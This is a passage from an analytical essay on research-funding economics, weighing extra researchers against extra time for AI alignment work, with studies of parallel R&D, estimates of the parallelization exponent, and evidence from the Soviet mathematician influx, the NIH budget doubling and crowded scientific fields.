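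Competition gives researchers a reason to choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two teams that each choose a project along a line. Projects that are closer together have more closely correlated results, and unusual projects at the ends of the line cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winning team takes the whole reward. When a team moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society gains from that, but the team doesn't, so both teams stay too close to the middle.

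Dasgupta and Maskin's model has two identical teams and no data, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. They thought the effect applies to academic science as well as to companies, because scientists compete to be first. They also noted that recorded cases of several groups independently making the same discovery understate the duplication, because historians rarely report the groups that tried the same thing and failed. AI agents built from one model may resemble each other more than any two research groups do.

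*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that duplication is still sometimes worthwhile, because repeated effort raises the chance that someone succeeds, though competing firms can repeat more than they should. In *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market*, Comanor and Scherer (2011) cite data showing that drug companies run few parallel programmes internally, and argue that mergers therefore threaten the variety between companies. If alignment teams behave the same way, a given number of new researchers are more likely to start a new path if they form their own team than if they join an existing one, where most will follow the current path.

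Trying several paths helps even more when the failure of one makes the others more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin mention basic research in which only one approach is right and nobody knows which. Ten independent paths with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If exactly one of ten approaches must be right, trying all ten makes success certain, given enough time to finish. This is the best case for adding researchers, but it requires someone to have listed all the candidates.

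### Learning from one another

Researchers trying different paths usually learn from each other before any of them finishes, because they publish failures as well as results and others change course. Whether this makes extra time or extra researchers more useful depends on whether others can learn from an attempt while it is under way or only after it ends.

Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and the lessons from a round of failures raise this to 10 percent. If twenty people each make one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 64 percent. Forty people in one round have an 87 percent chance, but twenty people with two rounds have a 96 percent chance, because they start the second round with better information. If researchers also learned more from a larger first round, adding people would make up some of the difference.

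Adding researchers can speed up the work much more if they share results. Take again the path of four steps, each of which takes one researcher five years on average. If ten researchers each work through all four steps alone, the first to finish takes 7.8 years on average. If they share every result immediately and all start on the next step together, each step takes half a year on average and the whole path takes two years. Doubling the number of researchers halves that time, so the speedup is proportional to headcount even though the steps must be done in order.

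This is a problem for the argument from serial work, because a long chain of steps makes time more valuable than people only when the steps have minimum durations or people can't use one another's results quickly. Soares's retreat to a mountain lair would be a step with a minimum duration. If each of the four steps needs at least two years out of its average of five, ten people who share everything take 9.2 years, and no number of people can finish in less than eight.

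### The economics of parallel projects

Economists began studying this trade-off to help the US Air Force decide how many aircraft designs to pay for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make the most sense when they aim for a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

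His best-known example, from a 1961 article, concerns a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good and needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it needs 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once, then develops a good one if it has one. The table gives the average results. Its last row covers an alternative that Scherer added in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), in which the Air Force builds a new prototype only after the previous one disappoints.

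| Strategy | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | 58.0 months | $90.0 million |
| 2 at once | 50.8 | $88.0 million |
| 3 at once | 46.5 | $90.8 million |
| 5 at once | 42.3 | $103.9 million |
| Up to 3, one after another | 65.7 | $80.4 million |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because the $10 million spent on it improves the chance of avoiding a development bill twice as high. Nelson estimated that if each month of delay cost $1 million, the Air Force should build three prototypes. Beyond three, the gains shrink because even a good design takes 40 months. Building prototypes one at a time is the cheapest plan but also the slowest, so the choice depends on how much an early result is worth.

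Scherer had shown in 1966 that this trade-off between speed and cost holds under many assumptions. When all projects have the same cost and chance of success, the cheapest plan is to start a few and then start more in each later period if none has worked. In one example, where each project had a 5 percent chance of success and the overall target was 95 percent, the best plan was to start 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects over six periods. The case for running projects in sequence is stronger if earlier ones teach something useful for later ones, and the case for running them together is stronger if simultaneous projects help one another or if a second success has value of its own.

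In alignment research, a second successful method is often worth having even after the first one works. For example, two methods of detecting deception in an AI model may catch different cases. In such cases, models of research that assume the search ends after one success underestimate the value of extra researchers.

In a later calculation, Scherer gave each attempt a 1 percent chance of success, a cost of $1,000 and a possible return of $25,000 a year. A company with one year does best to make 108 attempts, which gives it a 66 percent chance of success. With two years, it does best to plan up to 174 attempts, which raises the chance to 83 percent. The calculation assumes that nobody learns from failures. The second year helps because the company can skip the later attempts if an early one works, and so can afford to plan more of them. Third and fourth years add much less profit. A field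 with plenty of money and very little time would gain less from spreading out its attempts, because it could pay for all of them at once.

In the historical cases, people ranked the paths badly beforehand. In May 1942 the American atomic bomb project was supporting five ways of producing fissile material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. According to Scherer, the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved intractable, and its production plant was cancelled within a year. The project carried four of the methods into production. In the search that led to nylon, DuPont made 81 compounds in 1934 and pursued five of them further. Edison is said to have tried 1,600 materials for his lamp filament.

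These are famous successes, and Scherer found no systematic evidence of how widely companies and governments use parallel paths. They also had an easy and decisive test, which alignment mostly lacks. A filament, for example, could be tested by checking whether it glowed for long enough before burning out. Truchet and colleagues built the same condition into their definition, since the programs they studied return only correct answers.

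An alignment method may appear to work on current models and fail on a more capable one. Suppose each path has a 5 percent chance of producing a method that works and an equal chance of producing one that only seems to. With more paths, the field will have a method to announce sooner, but on average half of the announced methods will still only seem to work, however many researchers there are. More people can help test the methods, but if the decisive test is how a method performs on systems that nobody has built yet, they have to wait for those systems and then need enough time to act on the results.

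## Statistical estimates of the return to more researchers

Growth economists study how much faster technology advances across whole industries when a country employs more researchers. They have written this relationship as an equation and fitted it to data on crops, computer chips, software and national productivity.

### The research equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced the version that most of them now use:

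dA/dt = c·N^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology or knowledge, such as a crop's yield or a program's efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. N is the number of researchers, and c is a constant for how productive researchers are in general. The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress 1.41 times as fast, and if it is 0, they make progress no faster.

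The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the pace of new discoveries. When φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make later ones come faster. When it is below zero, earlier researchers have taken the easy discoveries and the rest take more work. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy notes that US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Constant yearly gains from constant effort imply a φ of about zero. In percentage terms, though, growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year. Many economists would say that ideas in corn breeding were getting harder to find, because they apply that phrase to any φ below 1.

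An influential earlier model by Paul Romer set both exponents to 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that data from industrialised countries contradict this, so he wanted φ below 1. Later US figures also fit Romer's model badly. Between 1948 and 2014, research input grew by 5.15 percent a year, or nearly thirtyfold in total, but productivity growth averaged only 1.41 percent a year and did not speed up.

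### Why time counts in full and headcount does not

Suppose that headcount stays constant and φ is below 1. Collecting the A terms on one side of the equation gives A^(−φ) dA = c·N^λ dt. Adding up both sides from today, when the level is A₀, until T years from now, when it is A_T, gives

(A_T^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / (1−φ) = c·N^λ·T

Headcount and time appear only on the right-hand side, as N^λ·T, so that product determines how far a field gets from its starting point. If λ is 0.5, a hundred people working for ten years give a product of 100. Doubling the headcount raises it to 141, while doubling the time raises it to 200. Reaching 200 in ten years would take 400 people.

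Doubling the time always multiplies N^λ·T by 2, while doubling the headcount multiplies it by 2^λ, which is 1.32 if λ is 0.4 and 1.62 if λ is 0.7. To match doubling the time, the field would need 5.7 times as many people if λ is 0.4 and 2.7 times as many if λ is 0.7. Doubling the headcount is better only if λ is above 1, which would mean that researchers help one another so much that the second hundred speed up the work more than the first hundred did.

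The value of φ doesn't affect this comparison. Reaching ten times today's level (set to 1) takes 9 units of c·N^λ·T if φ is 0 and 333 units if φ is −2. That is 37 times as much work, but the rate at which people can be traded for years is the same. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find therefore supports hiring more researchers and asking for more time equally, though people sometimes cite it as a reason for one or the other. It implies that there is more work to do, but doesn't show how well people can share it.

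When headcount changes over time, the sum of N^λ over the years replaces N^λ·T. If λ is 0.5, in the earlier example of a field that grows by 20 percent a year, twenty years give 3.5 times as much as ten, instead of seven times. Doubling the headcount at every date gives only 1.41 times as much.

The k in the Weibull formula for parallel paths corresponds to 1/λ in the research equation, although the Weibull formula gives the chance of one success and the research equation describes steady progress. For the mathematical conjectures that fit a k of about 1, λ would be about 1, and a k of 2 would correspond to a λ of 0.5.

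### Why most data cannot show λ

The best-known measurements come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which has the same title as Clancy's review. They compared research input with technical progress in several areas. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, for example, but the research effort behind each doubling grew nearly twentyfold over half a century. They found similar patterns in crop yields, years of life saved by medicine, and companies' sales and market value.

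For the US economy as a whole, they measured progress by total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated that 1 − φ was 3.1, assuming that λ was 1. Their paper is evidence that constant percentage growth needs more and more research, but because they assumed the value of λ, it provides no evidence about how well researchers work in parallel.

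They had little choice, because of how the data behave. When headcount and technology both grow at steady percentage rates, the research equation reduces to

growth rate of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of N

Only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ appears in the equation. The US growth rates of 1.41 and 5.15 percent give a ratio of 0.27, and every row of the following table fits those rates equally well.

| λ | 1 − φ | Effect of doubling the headcount on N^λ·T | Headcount needed to match twice the time |
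|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.15 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 1.46 | 1.32 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.7 | 2.56 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 3.65 | 2 times | 2 times |

When the number of researchers multiplies but growth stays flat, an economist can't tell whether the added researchers got in each other's way or the problems became harder. Only the first explanation is a reason to prefer more time to more researchers.

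*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts how fast technology would advance with AI researchers, uses a λ of 0.75 and a 1 − φ of 2.4. The ratio of those figures is 0.31, nearly the same as Bloom's 0.32, so it is almost impossible to tell the two sets of assumptions apart by looking at long-run growth. However, doubling the headcount is as good as doubling the time only under Bloom's assumptions.

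Data on spending can also make λ hard to estimate because they combine the number of people with the time each person works. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It put the cost of each further 1 percent improvement at very roughly $2,500 of human labour, which could pay one person for a certain number of days or two people for half as many.

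### Attempts to estimate λ separately

Statisticians can separate the two exponents if headcount sometimes changes without a matching change in the level of technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested how well this works with the available data. They added random fluctuations to the research equation and looked for the exponents that made the observed history most likely.

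Erdil and his co-authors began with Bloom's US data, which cover 67 years. Research input and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. By the usual rule of thumb, 67 observations this strongly correlated hold about as much information about the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations would. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.85, so the result is compatible with a λ of zero or of 2. In 6 of 100 runs on resampled data, λ came out negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. They concluded that the data gave only weak evidence that research input, as Bloom's group measured it, had affected productivity at all.

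Chess software gave a clearer result. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years, and its developers measure the playing strength of each new version. Erdil's team converted gains in strength into the computing time they would save, with about 100 rating points equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They used the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes as the input. The number of tests varied enough independently of the program's strength for them to estimate λ at 0.39 and 1 − φ at 0.48.

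They also looked at four other kinds of software, for which they had only an average rate of improvement over many years and a count of people who had published on the subject. With so little data, they had to start from a prior, meaning the values they thought plausible beforehand. They deliberately made it vague, with a median λ of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7.

| Data | Measure of research input | Estimate of λ | Range |
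|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | R&D spending divided by wages | 1.33 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

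The first two rows give 95 percent ranges, calculated from the standard errors, and the others give 90 percent ranges. The last four estimates are all above 1, which taken at face value would favour adding people over adding time. They deserve very little weight, because the prior already put half its probability above 1 and a single growth rate per field could do little to change that. Epoch AI, which carried out the work, also gives most weight to chess in its summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

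If the chess result held for research in general, matching a doubling of time would take about six times as much input, with a plausible range from 3.5 to 19 times. But the input is computer tests, and doubling the number of tests does not necessarily double the number of people with ideas to test. Erdil and colleagues also warn that cause and effect could run both ways, because developers may test more when a promising idea has just appeared. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing the input, but Erdil and colleagues looked for one in chess and didn't find it. The result also depends on one large jump in 2020, when the program began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and on how the model treats such jumps.

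### Estimates from economics

Economists have also estimated λ directly for countries and industries, often using patents to measure new knowledge. They call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, which can arise when, for example, patent races lead firms to duplicate one another's research. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises N^λ·T by 15 percent, and a field would need 32 times as many researchers to match the effect of doubling the time.

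The average estimate of λ, 0.2, is probably too low. Poor measures of research input pull estimates towards zero, because a badly measured input will seem to have less effect than it has. Patent counts, for instance, can change when the law changes, even if researchers are doing the same work. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research input by labour, and in studies that used a statistical technique designed to correct for mismeasurement and reverse causation. One would expect both patterns if bad data had lowered the average. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results may differ systematically from unpublished ones.

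A further reason for doubt comes from *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper on why growth has not accelerated as populations have grown. Severely diminishing returns to research would be one explanation, but the paper calls that assumption empirically questionable and says it almost rules out in advance any benefit from a larger population.

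The two most informative estimates of λ, 0.2 from the economic studies and 0.39 from chess, are both well below 1, and the US and other software estimates are too imprecise to contradict them. Doubling the time is therefore more likely than not to achieve more than doubling the headcount. How much more is very uncertain. With a λ of 0.2, it would take 32 times as many people to make up for the missing years, but a λ of 0.7 is still plausible and would require only 2.7 times as many.

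### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

All these estimates treat λ as the same for fields of any size. Taken literally, this means that enough researchers could finish any project in any length of time, however short. If λ is 0.4, then 1,800 times as many people could finish a 20-year project in one year, and about 35 million times as many could do it in a week.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. He sets out the formal model in an accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He notes that a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. But a research institute that does everything twice gets two copies of each discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.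 Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulation of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so the factory could use a larger team. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another example.

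In his model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If P is the largest number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy, then

effective N = the smaller of N and P

Suppose a field has 80 researchers, P is 100 and λ is 0.7. Doubling the headcount to 160 raises the effective number only to 100, so N^λ·T grows by 17 percent instead of 62 percent. A second doubling would add nothing. Soares's toy model has such a ceiling at 40 people.

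The ceiling can rise as tools improve, which makes extra time more valuable. Suppose a field already has more people than it can use, and P grows by 10 percent a year whatever the field does. If λ is 0.7, twenty years of work then produce about 2.9 times as much as ten, while doubling the number of researchers adds nothing. But Trammell treats raising P as a research problem of its own, so some of the surplus researchers could work on that. UK AISI is trying to raise the ceiling by splitting alignment theory into problems that outside specialists can take up.

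### Trammell's three cases

Trammell developed the model to study what happens once AI systems can do all AI research. Better algorithms would let the same computer chips run more AI researchers, which would then find even better algorithms. In the standard model, this loop would accelerate without limit if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research input behind it, which economists can judge from past data. Trammell thinks they also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, and he distinguishes three cases.

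In the first case, parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, so the ceiling never takes effect and the standard result holds. In the second case, it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general. Growth still accelerates without limit, but this takes longer. In the third case, it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. If the quality of algorithms has historically grown more slowly than research input, the loop does not take off in any of the three cases.

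Trammell also answers the objection that with enough chips, an AI company could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Experiments also include computations that must run in sequence, which takes less time with faster chips but not with more of them. The researchers must also make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies don't need years of education, but he thinks this would only raise the limit on the gains from working in parallel once, by a large amount, without removing it.

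The argument that some ceiling exists is hard to dispute, but Trammell doesn't estimate where it lies. He writes that the question has "barely been studied" and proposes measuring what increasingly large groups of AI agents achieve on one problem in a fixed time. He also thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, so the lack of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, the published estimates of λ describe fields below their ceilings. The estimates may be right for those fields but useless for predicting the effect of a hundredfold expansion.

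A sharp ceiling is also a simplification, and Amdahl's law gives a more gradual version. If one-tenth of a job is serial, a 1 percent increase in headcount raises the speed by 0.9 percent with one worker, 0.47 percent with ten, and 0.08 percent with a hundred. These figures are the values of λ that an economist would measure at each size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same possibility, that a growing population of researchers would share out the easily divided tasks first and leave those that are hard to divide. A λ measured in a small field is therefore likely to be too high for a larger one.

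### Applying the estimates to alignment

Nobody can estimate λ for alignment in this way, because there is no agreed series for A. Bloom's group had a milder version of this problem when they wanted to study the falling price of light. Good price data exist, but they could not work out which research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Alignment lacks data on output as well. Developers can track how often their models misbehave in tests, but once that rate falls to about zero it cannot measure further progress, and it may be weak evidence about more capable systems.

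The input would also be hard to count. An economist could count only people who describe themselves as alignment researchers, or include everyone in machine learning whose work might help. The narrow count tends to grow much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing. If the narrow count grew by 20 percent a year and the broad one by 5 percent, the estimated ratio of λ to 1 − φ would be four times as high with the broad count, given the same progress.

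Bloom's group also inferred the number of researchers from spending. They divided total R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That spending includes laboratories and computers, so when the number of these "effective" researchers doubles, the equipment normally grows along with the staff. A funder who doubles the number of alignment researchers but not their computers should expect a smaller gain than such an estimate implies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that computing power and research effort grew together in AI, so gains credited to researchers may have depended on the additional computers. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its software estimates.

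Erdil's survey cites a 2023 argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, so effective research input grows more slowly than headcount. The shortfall could be severe if progress is limited by the insight of a few people, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. But a young field that has been turning away strong applicants for lack of money could expand for a while without any drop in quality.

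National productivity is also the sum of progress on thousands of products. A new engineer can always improve a different one, and critics of Bloom's work, such as Guzey and Rischel, argue that most progress consists of creating new kinds of technology. People who need one particular result, such as a way to oversee systems more capable than themselves, cannot spread out like that, which suggests that λ is lower for alignment theory than for a whole economy. Alignment researchers should duplicate less work than companies do, because they publish much of their research and rarely race for patents. They can lose that advantage if the most relevant experiments happen inside competing AI companies that keep results to themselves.

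Better statistical methods will not solve the central problem as long as headcount and knowledge keep rising together. Economists would need a field whose headcount changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to how promising its research was, such as a new government programme or the arrival of scientists fleeing another country. They could then compare the field's output before and after the change.

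## Studies of scientific fields and teams that grew

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, for reasons unrelated to how promising American mathematics was. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used their arrival to study how a sudden influx of very good mathematicians affects a field.

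### Soviet mathematicians in America

Soviet and American mathematics had developed apart for most of 70 years. Soviet officials opened letters from abroad, and authors needed special permission to publish outside the country. The two groups came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After 1992, Americans in some fields therefore faced many new colleagues and rivals, while those in other fields saw little change.

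Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 American mathematicians and measured how closely each one's earlier work matched Soviet specialities. The 336 Soviet émigrés who settled in the United States published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In that period, an American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern exactly lost about 2.2 papers relative to one whose fields were unrelated to it. That is around a third of the average American's output.

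To find the effect on the whole field, they compared actual output with two forecasts of what Americans would have published without the influx. The first projected each person's output from their career before 1992. The second used data up to 2008 and removed the estimated effect of overlapping with Soviet work.

| Period | Forecast without the influx | Americans' papers | Émigrés' papers | Actual total |
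|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 a year | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 a year | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

Neither total differs significantly from its forecast. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled a gap left by Americans and did not greatly enlarge American mathematics. The evidence is stronger for the 1990s, when Americans fell short of the forecast by 607 papers a year, with a standard error of 190. Over the longer period the shortfall was 149, with a standard error of 167, so nearly all the émigrés' papers could have added to the total. The first forecast was also too low for the Americans least exposed to Soviet competition, who published 1,253 papers a year when it predicted 901.

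The displacement most likely happened because universities did not create many more research jobs. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty in departments that award doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the strongest departments shrank. Unemployment among new American doctorates had reached 12 percent in 1991. Some established mathematicians moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The number of people paid to do research hardly changed, so the episode can't show what a field gains when it adds newcomers to its existing staff.

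Money for salaries would not have removed all the competition, because journal space and readers' attention were also scarce. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, and also in countries whose mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world.

Some Americans gained a great deal from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, came from a community that had worked extensively on such problems, and Diaconis expected they would solve it together. But Borjas and Doran count papers and citations, so a solution to an old problem appears in their data as one more paper. They also do not compare the newcomers' contribution with what the Americans would have achieved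 with extra years.

Other studies look at fields that lost people. Fabian Waldinger found that when leading scientists left Germany in the Nazi era, their doctoral students suffered, but the colleagues who stayed published as much as before. Pierre Azoulay and two co-authors found that after a star scientist dies, the star's collaborators become much less productive. Losing a scientist seems to matter most to the people who were learning from them or working with them directly. A field that adds many juniors but few people able to teach them may therefore gain less than you would expect from its headcount.

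### A sudden rise in funding

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The large increases then stopped. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers who depended on grants, and the number of applications kept rising. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

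Training takes longer than the five years the growth lasted, so a student who began a six-year doctorate in 1998 would have finished in 2004, just after it ended. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used the episode to argue for smoother, more sustainable increases. The episode provides much less evidence about the effect on discoveries, because nobody can observe what biomedical science would have produced on a steady budget. Spreading the same money over ten years would also have given funders ten years of results to learn from, which makes it hard to separate the effect of extra researchers from that of extra time.

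A funder in a hurry can try to attract scientists who are already trained. Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), his own account of the study, describes how he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

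He estimated from scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter that they would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, more than any common NIH grant pays. The percentage measures how much a new project differs from a scientist's earlier papers, and changes of 30 percent are common. An earlier version of the work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

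Scientists mostly entered competitions close to their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top percentile for similarity between a scientist's work and the competition's subject had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to enter as being at the 80th percentile. The size of the fund mattered far less. UK AISI's attempt to state alignment problems in the language of complexity theory therefore makes sense, because it brings those problems closer to what specialists already work on.

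Myers (2020) reports in the published version of *The Elasticity of Science* that more productive scientists apply for the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of redirecting them. His figures are for biomedical scientists with years of specialised training. Mathematicians and programmers, who have no laboratory to rebuild, may cost less to move. Myers used scientists' applications and papers to estimate the cost of redirecting them, but he didn't measure whether the subjects they moved into advanced faster.

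### Crowded fields

Researchers in a growing field have more to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this can prevent new ideas from replacing old ones. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years with few papers in a subject to years with many.

The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the ranking a year later. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to its most-cited 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent, and the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

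Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to famous papers, so authors tie their work to those papers and avoid ideas that would be hard to place. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete for attention before any of them can spread. In a small field, a paper that eventually joined the top 0.1 percent typically took about nine years to get there. In the largest fields, successful papers took less than a year, so an idea that people need time to appreciate has little chance of succeeding.

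They also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. The next table gives their estimates. The last column is the size of the field multiplied by the share of highly disruptive papers.

| Papers a year | Share with a positive disruption score | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Number in the top 5 percent |
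|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

As a field grows, the share of highly disruptive papers falls steeply, but their number still rises. A field a hundred times as large produces about seven times as many, which corresponds to a λ of 0.42 if the number of papers stands in for headcount. A field with 100,000 papers produces only 1.7 times as many as one with 10,000, which corresponds to a λ of 0.22. These are rough estimates that compare different subjects and years, but they suggest that growth adds new directions more and more slowly, and they give no sign that it reduces them.

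Large fields also tend to be old, so age could explain part of the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, separate the effects of size and age on the ranking of the top 50. Within a subject, publishing ten times as many papers raises the correlation between one year's ranking and the next by 0.09, and 15 more years of age has the same effect. A hundredfold increase in papers would then raise it by 0.18, much less than the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Much of that difference therefore reflects age and differences between subjects.

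This is one of the few results that measure the effects of growth and time on the same scale. A field's leading papers become harder to displace as time passes, even if the field doesn't grow, so extra years won't necessarily leave it free to correct its mistakes. However, the figure measures the stability of a citation ranking, not how many problems the field solved in those 15 years.

Soares hoped that a new generation would see past the ideas its teachers took for granted. The supplement offers some evidence against a simple version of this. Whom an author cites depends much more on the field's size at the time of publication than on its size when the author entered. Veterans and newcomers both cite the famous papers more when the field is crowded, so recruiting a new generation may not reduce the influence of old ideas if it also makes the field much larger.

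The list of leading papers in a field can stay stable because they describe a method that works, which gives researchers no reason to replace it. Disruption scores can also fall because authors now tend to cite more works than they used to. Someone who cites a new paper is then more likely to cite its sources too, which lowers the paper's score even if its ideas are just as original. Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes. Their results are better evidence of how attention works in large fields than of how quickly knowledge grows.

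### When several people make the same discovery

Newcomers add little if they find what somebody else was about to find. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. The list shows that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

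In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to think about how often scientists independently make the same discovery. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. No one reaches for about 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more reach for each of the remaining 264. The men pick only about 632 apples because many of them reach for the same ones.

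If men reach for each apple m times on average, a share e^(−m) of the apples is left untouched. Doubling the number of men multiplies the number of apples picked by 1 + e^(−m), so the proportional gain equals the share that was untouched before the doubling.

| Hands per apple (m) | Share of picked apples that two or more people reached for | Extra apples from twice as many people |
|---|---|---|
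| 0.05 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |

Counting duplicate discoveries is therefore a way to estimate what extra researchers would add. More time helps because people can see which apples are already gone. If Price's thousand men take a second turn and avoid the empty places, they pick about 976 apples in all, while two thousand men with one turn pick 865. Real researchers know more about what others are doing than Price's men do, which reduces duplication, but they all prefer the biggest discoveries, which increases it. The actual amount of duplication could therefore be higher or lower than in Price's model.

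Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted duplicate projects in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require teams to deposit each shape in a public database before publication, and it stays hidden there for some months. Two teams that deposit the same molecule during this time must have solved it without seeing each other's result. Between 1999 and 2017, this happened 1,611 times, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent.

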